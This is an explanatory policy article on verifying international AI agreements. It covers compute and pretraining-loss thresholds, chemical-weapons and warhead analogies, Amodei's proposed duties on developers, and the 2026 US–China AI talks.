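*Algorithmic efficiency* is the amount of ability that developers get from a given amount of computation. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four years. The threshold would still catch the largest runs, but it would miss some that produce models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

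Fixed reporting thresholds have already become outdated in this way. An American executive order of 2023, revoked in 2025, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were each trained with fewer operations than that, and many with far fewer.

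A threshold on training also leaves out the computation used to run a model. A *reasoning model* can work through a problem at length before it answers, and its owner can often get better results by giving it more computation. Daley points out that this can add new capabilities without a new training run. No single answer uses nearly enough computation to reach a training threshold, however long the model works on it.

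Some researchers have suggested measuring the result of training instead. *Pretraining loss* measures how well a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, and a lower loss means better predictions. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on this measure. Pretraining loss would have registered the recent acceleration. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

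But pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage, *reinforcement learning*, in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning. It would also be harder to verify than a limit on computation, because inspectors would have to run the model on text that its developer had not seen.

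### Keeping the rule up to date

The Chemical Weapons Convention has two provisions for when its lists of chemicals, called schedules, become outdated. Its general purpose criterion covers poisons that are not listed, and its members can amend the schedules.

An equivalent criterion for AI is hard to write. The chemical rule works partly because the quantity held can be inconsistent with the stated purpose. A model allows no such check, since the same file may help one user design a vaccine and another a pathogen. The AI version would probably have to depend on what a model can do instead of its purpose. For example, the agreement could cover any model that passed an agreed test of skill in cyberattacks, even if its training run had been too small to declare. Scher and Thiergart caution that the science of such tests is at an early stage. The test would also come after training, so it could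 bring undeclared models under the agreement but could not give warning before they were trained.

Amending the threshold is easier in principle because it is a single number, but the chemical schedules did not change until 27 months after the Salisbury poisoning. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, it would fall about twelvefold in 27 months. A threshold that fell automatically each year, unless both parties agreed otherwise, would avoid some of the delay. However, as with the limit for phosgene, each reduction would bring more ordinary companies under the agreement.

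### Why a finished model resembles a warhead

Once training ends, the model is a file that no longer depends on the data centre that produced it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive smaller than a paperback. Like a warhead in a depot, it is small, secret, easy to store and hidden from satellites. The data centre is more like a missile silo, which satellites can see, and this is one reason to attach the agreement to the training run.

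Models are easier to authenticate than warheads in one respect. A computer can calculate a *hash* of a model's file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could use the hash to confirm that a model was the one they had tested, without learning how it worked. But as with warheads, identifying the declared models does not show that there are no undeclared ones.

Unlike warheads, AI models can be copied. A country that deletes a model may still have ten copies, and a thief can take a copy without leaving a gap in the inventory. Inspectors therefore cannot keep a running count of models as they did of mobile missiles. The number of copies in use is still limited because each needs chips to run, much as a warhead needs a missile. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model inside one data centre and watching that building closely, which only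 helps if it starts before anyone has taken a copy out.

Detection therefore has to come before the run ends. Daley writes that a system that finds a violation only after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning". Under the assumptions of the earlier cluster calculation, 10,000 chips need about 290 days for 10²⁶ operations, so monthly reports would leave plenty of time to react. If better methods cut the computation twelvefold, the same chips would finish in about 24 days, possibly before the first report was due. Daley therefore calls for continuous checks during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and consequences that begin with closer inspection.

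### Amodei's alternative: duties on developers

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines American legislation that would attach duties to developers and their models instead of to chips or a number of operations. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects a pause in AI development but argues that companies need to slow down. The outline has five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
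- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A significantly more capable model could not help to develop its successors for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days.
- Models that reached certain capability thresholds could not proceed without matching improvements in safety and security.

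According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the evaluators follow the example of bank supervisors, and the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Banking is a good precedent within one country, where supervisors can examine a bank's records because both answer to the same government. Evaluators with similar access could see what a model can do without relying on the size of its training run.

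Arms control offers much less precedent. The Chemical Weapons Convention also relies on national laws and officials, but no treaty described so far gives a rival's inspectors the access an employee has. China and the United States would be very unlikely to accept each other's evaluators on those terms. The waiting period would be particularly hard to check from abroad, because a breach would depend on how a company's own staff used a model in their research. The nearest precedent is the Iran deal's requirement that Iran get approval before building a prototype of a new centrifuge for mechanical testing.

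Amodei proposes to answer foreign competition by combining domestic rules with strong export controls and better security. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that these measures would include blocking Chinese access to data centres over the internet. Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports most of the principles but thinks an international deal is probably necessary, because a safe slowdown would take many years and the American lead is much shorter. Lifland would also rather cap the computing power used for AI research than set capability thresholds. A cap would be easier to state as a number, but inspectors would have to distinguish research from other work on the same chips.

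### Talks between Washington and Beijing

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House described the dialogue's task as exchanging views on risks and benefits (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said the dialogue had started.

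As announced, neither step obliges a government to declare a training run. The incident channel would help after something had gone wrong, whereas Daley's agreement would provide notice before a model existed. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the two presidents also agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this would work. That promise would be harder to verify than a compute threshold, because counting chips or operations would not reveal how commanders use their software.
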